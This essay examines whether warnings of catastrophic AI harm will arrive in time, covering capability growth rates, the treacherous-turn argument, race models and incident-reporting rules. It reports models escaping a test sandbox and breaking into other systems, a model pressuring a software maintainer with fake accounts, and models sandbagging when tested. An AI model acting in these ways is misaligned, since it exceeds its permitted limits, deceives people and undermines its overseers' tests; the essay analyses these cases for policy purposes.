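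A reader of the post asked whether the difference matters if a system goes from a preschooler's intelligence to far beyond any human's in 24 hours. Kulveit replied that such a fast learner would probably have had impressive predecessors, and that a developer with quick automatic checks could still halt the training. The reader thought even a year or two might be too short, because the safety problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause. Another commenter suggested the real issue is whether the change happens faster than people can respond. That seems right, and a further advantage is that people can measure speed.

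The evaluation group METR measures AI capabilities with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

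If an ability grows at a steady rate, the lead time is

lead time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / alarm level)

Suppose that a time horizon of 1,000 hours would be dangerous and that developers set an alarm at 250 hours. They would have about seven months of warning, the time it takes for the horizon to double twice. If a safeguard took two years to build, the alarm would have to be set at about 10 hours, which public models have already passed. An alarm set that low would also be hard to take seriously, because the systems that triggered it would be far too weak to do the harm.

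Smooth growth can also produce a sudden rise in successful attacks. Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 100 hours, and a model's odds of completing it equal its time horizon divided by 100 hours.

| Time | Time horizon | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 1% | 90% |
| One year later | 10 hours | 9% | 39% |
| Two years later | 100 hours | 50% | 0.1% |

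Someone who watched ten attempts at the start and ten more a year later could easily see at most one success. A year after that, half of all attempts would succeed, although the underlying ability had grown at the same rate throughout. But time horizons do not measure harm. Real attacks include obstacles that METR's tasks leave out, and a model with a horizon of 27 hours still fails half of the tasks of that length.

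### A different population of attackers

Henderson and colleagues estimated cyber risk using insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, almost all of which came from attacks that people planned and carried out. Those attackers had the necessary skills, and many wanted money. If AI gives the same skills to people with other aims, the old claims will cover the wrong population of attackers.

Suppose 1,000 people could carry out a very destructive attack, and one in 10,000 people with that ability would want to. The expected number of attackers is 0.1, so a record of several years would most likely contain none. If AI raised the number of people with that ability to 11,000, the expected number of attackers would be 1.1, and the chance of at least one would be about 67%. Even a curve that fitted the old claims well would miss this change.

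The claims also predate attacks by AI agents that nobody told to attack. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that in 2026 such agents, developed by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into hundreds of systems belonging to companies and governments in the United States and Australia. The motives and limits of human criminals are a poor guide to how such agents behave. For example, a criminal who wants a ransom has a reason to leave the victim able to pay, but an agent may not.

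### When a quiet record means little

An attacker with a powerful method may avoid using it for small gains. During the Second World War, British commanders limited how they acted on decoded German messages, because Germany would have changed its ciphers if it had noticed that its messages were being read. A state that could break modern encryption would have the same reason to keep that ability secret. Ransomware gangs earn money from each attack, so they have less reason to hold back, and their activity is easier to observe.

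A clean record is weaker evidence of safety if AI systems can hide problems. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous. If a dangerous system would pass testing only 20% of the time, a clean test should lower that estimate to about 2%. If it could hide the problem well enough to pass 95% of the time, a clean test should lower the estimate only to about 9.5%.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described an extreme version of this problem, the treacherous turn. A weak AI system cooperates with its developers, and does so more convincingly as it becomes more capable. Once it is strong enough to get its way without them, it stops cooperating. The argument can be set out as five premises:

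1. The system has a goal that conflicts with what its developers want.
2. It recognises that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out.
3. It can behave well for as long as that serves its goal.
4. It can judge whether an attempt to act on the goal would succeed.
5. It gains the abilities in premises 2 to 4 before it becomes able to succeed.

If all five are true, the first serious attempt succeeds, and no failed attempts come before it. The argument holds even if each ability grows smoothly, as long as the abilities arrive in this order.

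Critics mainly dispute the fifth premise. They expect many AI systems with different abilities and goals, some of which would act too early or hide their intentions badly. A system might trick a chief executive into handing over money long before any system could seize control of a country. Others might act while still weak because their developers were about to replace them. People who deceive others often misjudge their chances and get caught, and the critics see no reason why AI systems would be different.

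Defenders of the argument reply that the systems may be fairly similar, because developers copy each other's methods and many products run on the same underlying model. Systems with the same flaw might all wait for the same opportunity. The critics answer that further training makes products differ even when they share a model, and that similarity does not guarantee cooperation, since people are very similar and still fail to coordinate.

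The chance of a warning depends heavily on which side of this disagreement is right. Suppose 20 systems have a dangerous goal, and each has a 10% chance of acting too early and revealing it. The chance that at least one does so is 88% if they are independent, but only 10% if they all make the same judgement. Real systems probably fall between these extremes, and where they fall may change as a few models come to run more of the world's software.

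### Two incidents in July 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence about how capable systems fail. In the first, according to OpenAI's technical report, its staff were testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out, attacked OpenAI's own research systems and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research model did most of this.

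OpenAI concluded that the models were trying to solve the test and that nobody had intended this behaviour. According to the report, the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Smaller incidents preceded the break-in. In May, agents had used an internal software store in unexpected ways to exchange messages, and in early July they had compromised the same store and caused an outage. OpenAI's response to these incidents, whatever it was, did not prevent the break-in.

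Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, covered the company's disclosure on 22 July. Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI* that by late August the company itself was calling the incident a "warning shot" to the world. Its plan included stronger isolation for tests, more monitoring of its models' written reasoning, changes to training and a central incident-response team.

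The second incident came to light six days after Cameron's article. On 28 July, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw data leaving a testing system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the staff reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge and found ten in which an AI agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic counted nine affected runs among Mythos 5's 43, or about one in five, which apparently leaves one affected run among the other 79.

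In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The code was never accepted, and AISI (2026) concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the attempt caused no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it acknowledged that this partly enabled the behaviour. It has since improved the isolation and monitoring of its tests. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic also judged the model's conduct severe.

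AISI later replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate therefore cannot show whether their training was better or whether they behaved better partly because they believed someone was watching.

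Both incidents support the critics of the treacherous turn, since very capable models misbehaved in ways that people noticed. The incidents offer little evidence for the first premise. OpenAI attributed its models' actions to a determination to complete the task, and deceiving a stranger to complete a task is different from hiding a long-term goal from a developer. But the incidents make the premises about ability more plausible, because these models could deceive people and escape from a sandbox. The failures people noticed also don't show how many others were missed.

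Neither incident would much change a curve fitted to financial losses, and AISI's would count as zero. An analyst who waited for large losses would have learned almost nothing from either.

### Whether warnings lead to action

People who worry about AI disagree about whether incidents like these change anything. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they mostly do not. By August 2025, AI models had cheated on tests, lied, and tried to escape in laboratory experiments, and the general reaction was "a collective shrug". Each case happened in an artificial setting or did little damage, so people could explain it away. On this account, the subject would be old news by the time a more competent attempt came along.

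A near miss is especially easy to explain away because nothing terrible happened. People can disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or proof that the safeguards worked. Even a real disaster could lead people to the wrong response. The supplement suggests that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that the world needed better AI as quickly as possible to defend against the next one.

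The supplement also gives a reason to doubt that developers could learn much from a failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. The supplement argues that AI developers usually retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. The inquiries of 2026 were more like an accident investigation. OpenAI published a detailed account of what its models did, and AISI replayed its scenario under different conditions. But neither produced the kind of understanding an engineer has of a faulty part.

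Others think concern can grow without a disaster. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had set one off, and politicians who came to believe that AI threatened their own lives would have a strong reason to act early. Events in 2026 give this view some support. Pazzanese reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI joined other AI leaders in calling for slower development, and that in September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models because of safety concerns. No AI catastrophe had occurred. But a company can reverse its own pause, and Anthropic released a stronger model in November, so the industry as a whole did not stop.

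Past disasters suggest that the response depends heavily on what is already in place.

| Event | Circumstances | International response |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | little radiation released, no harm abroad | no new treaty, though the United States reformed its own rules |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | a United Nations framework and substitute chemicals already existed or were close | binding limits on the responsible chemicals in 1987 |
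| Chernobyl, 1986 | fallout across Europe, and an international nuclear agency with experts and legal staff | two binding conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | another accident of the highest severity rating | a non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | millions of deaths, but a disputed origin | no global ban on making viruses more dangerous in laboratories |

A strong response seems more likely when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, a capable institution exists, a remedy is ready and governments want to act. A large disaster does not guarantee a strong response, as COVID-19 shows. However, these few famous cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. Fukushima also happened 25 years after Chernobyl, which had already led to new rules, so there may have been less left to agree on.

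The July incidents fit the pattern fairly well. Their causes were unusually clear because OpenAI and AISI had records of what the models did. One part of the problem, the weak isolation of tests, had a ready remedy, and both organisations improved their isolation. There was no equally simple remedy for models that ignore the limits of a task. Responding would be harder after an epidemic that someone started with AI's help, because investigators might never establish where it came from, let alone whether AI had made a difference.

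A strong response can also be misdirected. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which had not carried them out. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns AI companies that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would make "unpredictable, heavy-handed regulations" more likely. It argues that companies should therefore prepare now, and that they should take attacks with conventional weapons as seriously as chemical or biological attacks.

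### A race in which the warning cancels out

Rivals might believe a warning completely and keep racing anyway. Tan (2025, revised May 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries or companies that are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both sides suffer a loss D. When the runner-up gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

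leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

The leader's and follower's payoffs include the same expected loss, so the advantage of leading is πV − I, whatever the size of the shared loss D. Suppose the prize V is 100, the cost I is 10 and the chance of safety π is 80%. If the shared loss is 100, the leader expects 50 and the follower −20. If a warning leads both sides to believe the loss would be 1,000, the leader expects −130 and the follower −200. Leading is better by 70 in both cases. Tan concludes that a warning alone will not stop the race.

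Expecting a disaster to do more damage could even speed up the race. Suppose each side believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Each then sees an extra benefit in getting there first, equal to the difference of 10 percentage points times D, the damage an unsafe system would do. Raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises that benefit from 10 to 100.

Tan's result depends on what people learn from the warning. He assumes they learn that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. The July incidents were mainly evidence that AI systems are less safe than people had thought, which lowers π. This kind of warning does weaken the incentive to race, because an unsafe system wins no prize. In the same example, a fall in π from 80% to 40% cuts the advantage of leading from 70 to 30, and at 10% the advantage disappears.

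The model also assumes that if one side holds back, the other will go ahead. Suppose instead that both could wait and receive zero. Each side would still prefer to deploy before the warning, because 50 is better than zero. After the warning, each would prefer to wait, because zero is better than −130, but only if it trusted the other to wait too. A warning could therefore make possible an agreement that neither side would have kept before. Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) that has a similar result: cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way.

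Both accounts give governments an important role. In Tan's account, a warning works if it leads governments to penalize whoever deploys an unsafe system, or to guarantee the loser a share of the gains. In the other account, each side needs a way to check that its rival has stopped.

### Predictions about a first major attack

A warning is harder to explain away if people have written down in advance what to expect. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) did this at Harvard's Belfer Center in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI's help may occur. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper describes two hypothetical scenarios and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors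 and governments could contribute to an attack.

The threshold for "major" that Casper gave Pazzanese matches the casualty and damage figures in California's SB 53. Casper also thinks the AI involved will probably be either a poorly safeguarded model that a company runs on its own servers or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

An attack using a company's well-protected model would count against that prediction. But people would be tempted to call any model that had helped a terrorist poorly safeguarded, so the prediction would be easier to test if someone graded each model's safeguards before an attack. The other half of the prediction, about whether the model's weights were public, is easier to check because investigators could tell as soon as they identified the model.

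Such predictions cannot establish how likely an attack is, and nobody can check their accuracy until one happens. Terrorists already use AI in smaller ways. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. Juelich, who also co-wrote the Belfer paper, describes the group as only the start. Boko Haram's use of AI is evidence that terrorists will adopt the technology, but a group can use AI every day without getting closer to a biological weapon.

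## Whether these risks favour evidence-driven policy

Governments have to make rules for AI before anyone can check a prediction about the first major attack. One approach is evidence-driven policy, in which observed harms, measurements and tests determine how strict the rules are, and officials revise them as the evidence changes. The argument for using it on continuum risks has four premises:

1. The hazard causes small harms that people can observe.
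2. The small harms are informative about the large ones.
3. The information arrives early enough for people to act on it.
4. Institutions do act on it.

If all four are true, a government can start with light rules and tighten them as harm grows, without first settling whether warnings of catastrophe are right. If any of the four is false, the government could follow the evidence carefully and still be unprepared.

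Self-driving cars come close to satisfying all four. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and it has records of how many miles the cars drive autonomously, so officials can see whether collisions per mile are rising. The same fault, such as failing to notice a pedestrian, can cause a near miss or a death. A single crash can kill only a few people, and a regulator can then take the cars off the road.

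### What small harms reveal

Most AI harms come without such records. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a count of reported incidents mixes three quantities:

reported incidents = incidents per use × amount of use × share of incidents reported

If twice as many people use a product and the press reports a 50% larger share of its failures, reports triple even though the product is no more dangerous.

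Abraham and colleagues could divide harms from self-driving cars by miles driven, but for deepfakes they had to estimate use from the popularity of eight software projects on a code-sharing site. They found statistical models inadequate on their own in both cases. They recommend that panels of experts use the models to place each harm in one of six phases, as health agencies did with COVID-19. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated", with different policies for each. Such a panel could usefully assess deepfake fraud, but it could place an AI-assisted epidemic only under "no evidenced occurrence", which the paper warns does not mean that the danger is absent.

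Cyberattacks satisfy the first premise best, because insurers, police and criminals' own websites all record them. These records are less informative about AI's part in the attacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite a 32% rise in identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025 and think AI very likely contributed to it. They judge AI's contribution to ransomware attacks on industrial organisations to be limited, although these attacks rose by 87% in a year. An official who measured the danger from AI by the growth of each kind of attack would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

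The second premise is only partly true of cyberattacks. Past outages show which kinds of supplier can halt an industry, which is a good guide to where the next outage could do the most damage. They show nothing about undiscovered flaws in cryptography, and little about attackers who want destruction instead of money.

For biological misuse, the first premise is mostly false, since there have been few attacks to observe and most involved agents that do not spread between people. Researchers have to use substitutes such as written tests and laboratory trials. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study of weapons work might break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers instead test people on harmless tasks that need similar skills. Governments also keep much of the relevant information secret.

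Researchers can easily produce small persuasive effects in experiments, but such effects are hard to find elsewhere. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies that investigated influence operations found little sign that people had shared the content widely, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. Those figures could mean that AI persuasion has little effect in practice, or that effective persuasion rarely looks misleading enough to be flagged. Neither the experiments nor these figures show how shifts of a few points would lead to political control, so we don't know whether the second premise holds.

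### Lead time and response time

Waiting for evidence is safe only if

lead time > response time

Response time runs from the first usable signal to a working protection, including the time people need to recognise the signal, agree on a response and carry it out.

The last of these steps can be slow by itself. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). METR estimates that the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would increase 32-fold in 18 months. If the best public model could manage 27-hour tasks when the bill became law, the best one 18 months later would manage tasks of about 860 hours, or five months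 of full-time work. If Congress first took a year to pass the bill, the increase over the whole 30 months would be about 320-fold.

The effect of this on any particular attack depends on how difficult the attack is, so harm would not necessarily grow 32-fold. The table again makes the simple assumption that a model's odds of success equal its time horizon divided by the time a skilled person would need.

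| Time a skilled person would need | Chance of success at a 27-hour horizon | Chance of success after 32-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 73% | 99% |
| 1,000 hours | 2.6% | 46% |
| 10,000 hours | 0.3% | 8% |

The chance of success barely changes for the easy attack but rises about 30-fold for the hardest one. If the most destructive attacks are also the most difficult, a government that watched everyday incidents would see little change while the most destructive ones became feasible. This is a problem for both the second and third premises.

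The calculation has limits. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are a poor guide to laboratory work or persuasion. Defenders can use the same models. The trend might also slow. If time horizons doubled only once a year, they would grow less than threefold in 18 months.

Whether there is time to act after evidence of a problem appears depends on the hazard. Companies notice a faulty update within hours and can often fix it within days, so ordinary outages leave time to react. Replacing a weak encryption algorithm takes years, and an enemy might learn of the weakness first. In biology, measuring the risk can take up all the time available to respond, because developers release new models before a laboratory trial can finish.

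Persuasion probably allows more time. Chatbots become more persuasive fairly slowly as models grow, and taking control of a country would require many further steps. But the extra time helps only if someone is watching for warning signs, and nobody regularly measures how chatbots affect political opinion over months or years.

### Whether institutions act

Responses to past disasters varied a great deal, depending on whether a capable institution and a remedy already existed. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI governance is weak in this respect. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and misuse, and barely cover how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Such preparation benefits everyone, but the burden falls on whoever does it, so each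 organisation has a reason to leave it to others.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to prevent a shared loss. When players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed.

Suppose ten people will each lose $50 unless the group raises $100. If nine have paid $10, the tenth should pay too, because $10 saves them $50. Now suppose the group knows only that the required sum is between zero and $200, with every amount equally likely. One person's $10 then raises the chance of success by just 5 percentage points, which is worth $2.50 to them, so they do better to keep the money. Better evidence about dangerous capabilities could therefore make cooperation worthwhile for all companies, as well as informing each one separately.

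### A verdict for each hazard

| Premise | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can observe small harms | yes, though counts are incomplete | rarely | in experiments, seldom elsewhere |
| Small harms inform about large ones | for shared suppliers, but not for hidden flaws or new kinds of attacker | weakly | unknown |
| The signal comes in time | for outages, but perhaps not for broken cryptography | doubtful | probably, if anyone measures it |
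| Institutions respond | quickly to outages, slowly to shared weaknesses | partly, through developers' safeguards | little so far |

The argument for evidence-driven policy holds for much of the range of harm from cyberattacks. Governments can use recorded losses to guide their rules on ransomware, software updates and dependence on single suppliers. But they should not use those losses to decide how fast to replace weak cryptography or protect power stations, because the record would look much the same until shortly before a disaster.

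The argument fails for biological misuse. A government that waited for small AI-assisted attacks before preparing for a large one might never see any, or the first attack might cause an epidemic. It can still use tests, trials and reports of blocked attempts, but it would then be relying on predictions of the harm rather than smaller cases of it.

The case for collecting evidence before imposing strict rules is strongest for mass persuasion, because the size of the danger is so unclear and there is probably time to study it. At present, though, there is very little evidence to guide policy, and only long studies of real use could change that.

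### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives, so a government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

Their own review, which used evidence from before December 2025, shows how quickly such evidence becomes outdated. They wrote that AI systems lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption, and that no one had reported AI carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company without anyone telling them to. By December, unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on.

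Policies adopted early can also fail as the technology changes. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, and these thresholds do not count the extra computing power.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as evidence. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He then asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) counted as evidence not only recorded harms but also historical comparisons, simulations and tests in which experts try to make a system fail. They noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict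 that it would do enormous damage.

That example is persuasive about nuclear weapons because the physics is well understood. Predictions about AI-assisted epidemics depend on much weaker theory, as the spread in expert forecasts shows. Broadening the definition of evidence therefore lets governments consider such predictions but does not make them reliable.

Bommasani and colleagues also recommended that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. This keeps people from blaming AI for dangers that existed before it. The Active Site trial measured something close to marginal risk, because its control group could use the internet.

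The result depends on the baseline, however. According to Bengio and colleagues, some companies describe the risk they will accept in terms of how much a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Suppose each new model makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the last one. Every release looks like a small change, but after ten releases the attack is about six times as likely to succeed. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline from before AI would show the whole increase.

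### Does a high standard of evidence protect anyone?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments systematically neglect some risks when they demand strong evidence before acting. Harms that are hard to measure receive less attention than those that are easy to measure. Companies also choose what to disclose. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause.

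Evidence-driven policy handles unprecedented harms worst, because a system can work well until the day it fails. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if every launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would occur about 5% of the time, so *Challenger*'s record was much weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed.

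Casper and colleagues also see a historical pattern in calls for more evidence. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco unless "reasonably positive evidence" supported it. In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. In both debates, industries used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

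These cases support part of the argument. Tobacco caused a great many observable deaths, so the first two premises held, and governments were still slow to act. But the companies suppressed or disputed evidence that already existed, whereas nobody is known to be hiding evidence of an AI-assisted epidemic. The comparison therefore supports making companies disclose what they know more than it supports restricting what they build. It is also selective, because it leaves out warnings that proved false. Bommasani and colleagues discuss the same two industries and state that they do not assume AI companies have the same motives.

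The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

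A poor threshold matters more when it triggers a stricter rule. A limit on computing power that wrongly triggers a ban may deprive the public of a useful product, while one that wrongly triggers a duty to register creates some unnecessary paperwork for a company.

Companies may not produce evidence of risks unless they are required to. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that investigates a risk can therefore end up worse off than one that doesn't. If every developer has to write a risk assessment, none gains an advantage by avoiding the subject. The paper lists 15 measures of this kind. In February 2025, only two of the seven jurisdictions it compared, Brazil and the European Union, fully required incident reporting.

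Others worry that a lower standard of evidence would let governments act on speculation. A forum post, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, criticises short forecasts for advanced AI that rest on stories, improvised models or evidence about something else. It compares such models to the spreadsheets that city politicians use to justify a railway they already want. It also objects to the evidence dilemma as described in the 2025 edition of the safety report, arguing that phrases such as "impending risk" assume a danger that the evidence has not established.

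The objection that the evidence supports a different claim applies to the 32-fold figure above if anyone treats it as a forecast of harm. But the post's standard is hard to apply evenly. One reader replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision and may also lack rigorous support. The author answered that money not spent on AI could go to causes with proven benefits. That is a fair point about charitable budgets, but it applies less well to a regulator that has to decide whether a company may release a model.

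The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. The post supports research and general preparation for emergencies, including digital ones, because these are cheap and useful in many crises. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can justify delaying a ban. The two sides mainly disagree about whether governments should adopt expensive restrictions before the evidence is strong.

A numerical example shows why it can be best to gather cheap evidence about whether a hazard is real before regulating it. Suppose a hazard, if real, has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and a rule costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance. If the hazard is real, the rule prevents an expected $5 billion of losses a year. If there is only a 10% chance that it is real, the expected benefit falls to $0.5 billion a year, which is less than the rule costs.

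A study that settled the question would have a 10% chance of leading to a rule with a net benefit of $3 billion a year, so it would be worth $300 million for every year the rule was in force. On these numbers, a government should pay for the study now and postpone the rule, provided the study can settle the question before the disaster happens.

### Deciding in advance

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular step if a specified sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, helped popularise the idea for AI. A developer might promise that if one of its models can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the developer will add stronger security, restrict access and monitor use before releasing it. A sceptic who expects no model to have that ability gives up little by agreeing.

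Such a commitment shortens response time because people debate how to respond before the signal arrives. If the developer has also built the safeguard in advance, the remaining delay is the time needed to run the test and switch the safeguard on. A promise to start building it once the signal arrives would save much less time.

By the end of 2025, most leading developers had written policies of this kind. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published or updated one that year. They also describe several cases in which developers acted because a condition was met. OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and Google added them after a model triggered an early warning.

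The companies therefore acted on doubt rather than proof of harm. The later Active Site result suggests that they may have acted sooner than necessary, although the trial could not exclude a moderate effect. Acting too soon would have been a fairly minor mistake, because a company can loosen a filter that proves too strict, whereas it could not undo an epidemic.

These commitments have other weaknesses. The developer usually writes the condition, runs the test and decides whether the model has passed, and it can change the condition later. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor crosses a threshold without them. That may be realistic, but one careless company could then lead another to weaken its protections.

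The tests can also fail to detect an ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. The commitments leave out many tools. One survey they cite found that only 3% of 375 specialised AI tools for biology had any safeguards.

Mengesha proposes extending the idea beyond AI companies with a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file their planned response, its trigger and the resources they had set aside for it. The authority could then look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to cut off a dangerous system. Organisations might file plans they would never carry out, so Mengesha suggests that they post a bond and lose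 it if they fail to act. The registry is still a proposal, but a first version could be easy to set up because organisations can exchange plans without agreeing on how likely each emergency is.

### Reporting incidents

If-then commitments mostly depend on tests before release, while incident reporting is meant to reveal what happens afterwards. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

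The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025. The code's high-risk areas include large-scale manipulation, which is missing from SB 53's list of catastrophic risks.

The difference between the two American reporting deadlines, 72 hours and 15 days, matters in an emergency, such as a stolen model or an attack in progress, but much less for keeping up with AI progress. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about 2% in 72 hours and 10% in 15 days. They grow 32-fold in the 18 months that a new measure might take to start. Agreeing on a decision in advance could save a year, far more than the days saved by faster reporting.

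A deadline is also useless if an incident does not count as reportable. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (April 2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues used precedents from public health, finance and other fields to draw up eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. They applied the criteria to ten cases, with three possible outcomes: escalation, a lower-level alert or no action.

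| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | state-linked cyber-espionage that used Claude; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted where AI developers would collect it as training data |
| Alert | an exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
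| No action | an alleged ricin plot in India; reported military use of AI to select targets; an alleged failure by OpenAI to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked well for single severe events with an identifiable AI cause, but less well for harms that built up from many small cases. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, and no single image would have been severe enough to escalate. The case met the criteria only because one of them groups incidents with a common cause. SB 53 has no such provision, and Gomez and colleagues think the EU's act does not put the idea into practice. European financial firms, by contrast, already have to group computer failures that share a cause.

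Both laws also tend to require that harm has already occurred. As Gomez and colleagues read SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. A developer might know about the theft on the first day and never learn what the thieves did with the model. International health rules avoid this problem for the most dangerous diseases. A country must report even a single case of smallpox at once.

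They found one SB 53 trigger that does not depend on confirmed harm, and it covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. The July incident at the UK's AI Security Institute would probably not have met it, because Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer of an outside software project. The malicious code did no damage, yet the incident was much more informative about future cyberattacks than a typical ransomware claim. It also resembled the attack on a maintainer in the table, which had happened months earlier and led only to an alert.

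The rejected cases show a weakness in the study's criteria, which exclude an incident at the first step if AI did not help to cause it. That rule is sensible for a system meant to track AI failures. But the ricin plot and the school shooting are both evidence of how many people want to commit mass violence, one of the largest uncertainties in estimates of biological risk. Someone should record such cases, even if an AI incident system is the wrong place for them.

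Ten cases are too few to show how often real incidents would be missed. The researchers chose well-known incidents and classified them by their own judgement, so the study also provides little evidence about false alarms. They based their criticism of the two laws on a comparison of the legal texts and did not test how each law would apply to the ten incidents. The study is good evidence that the gaps exist, but not of how much harm will go undetected as a result.

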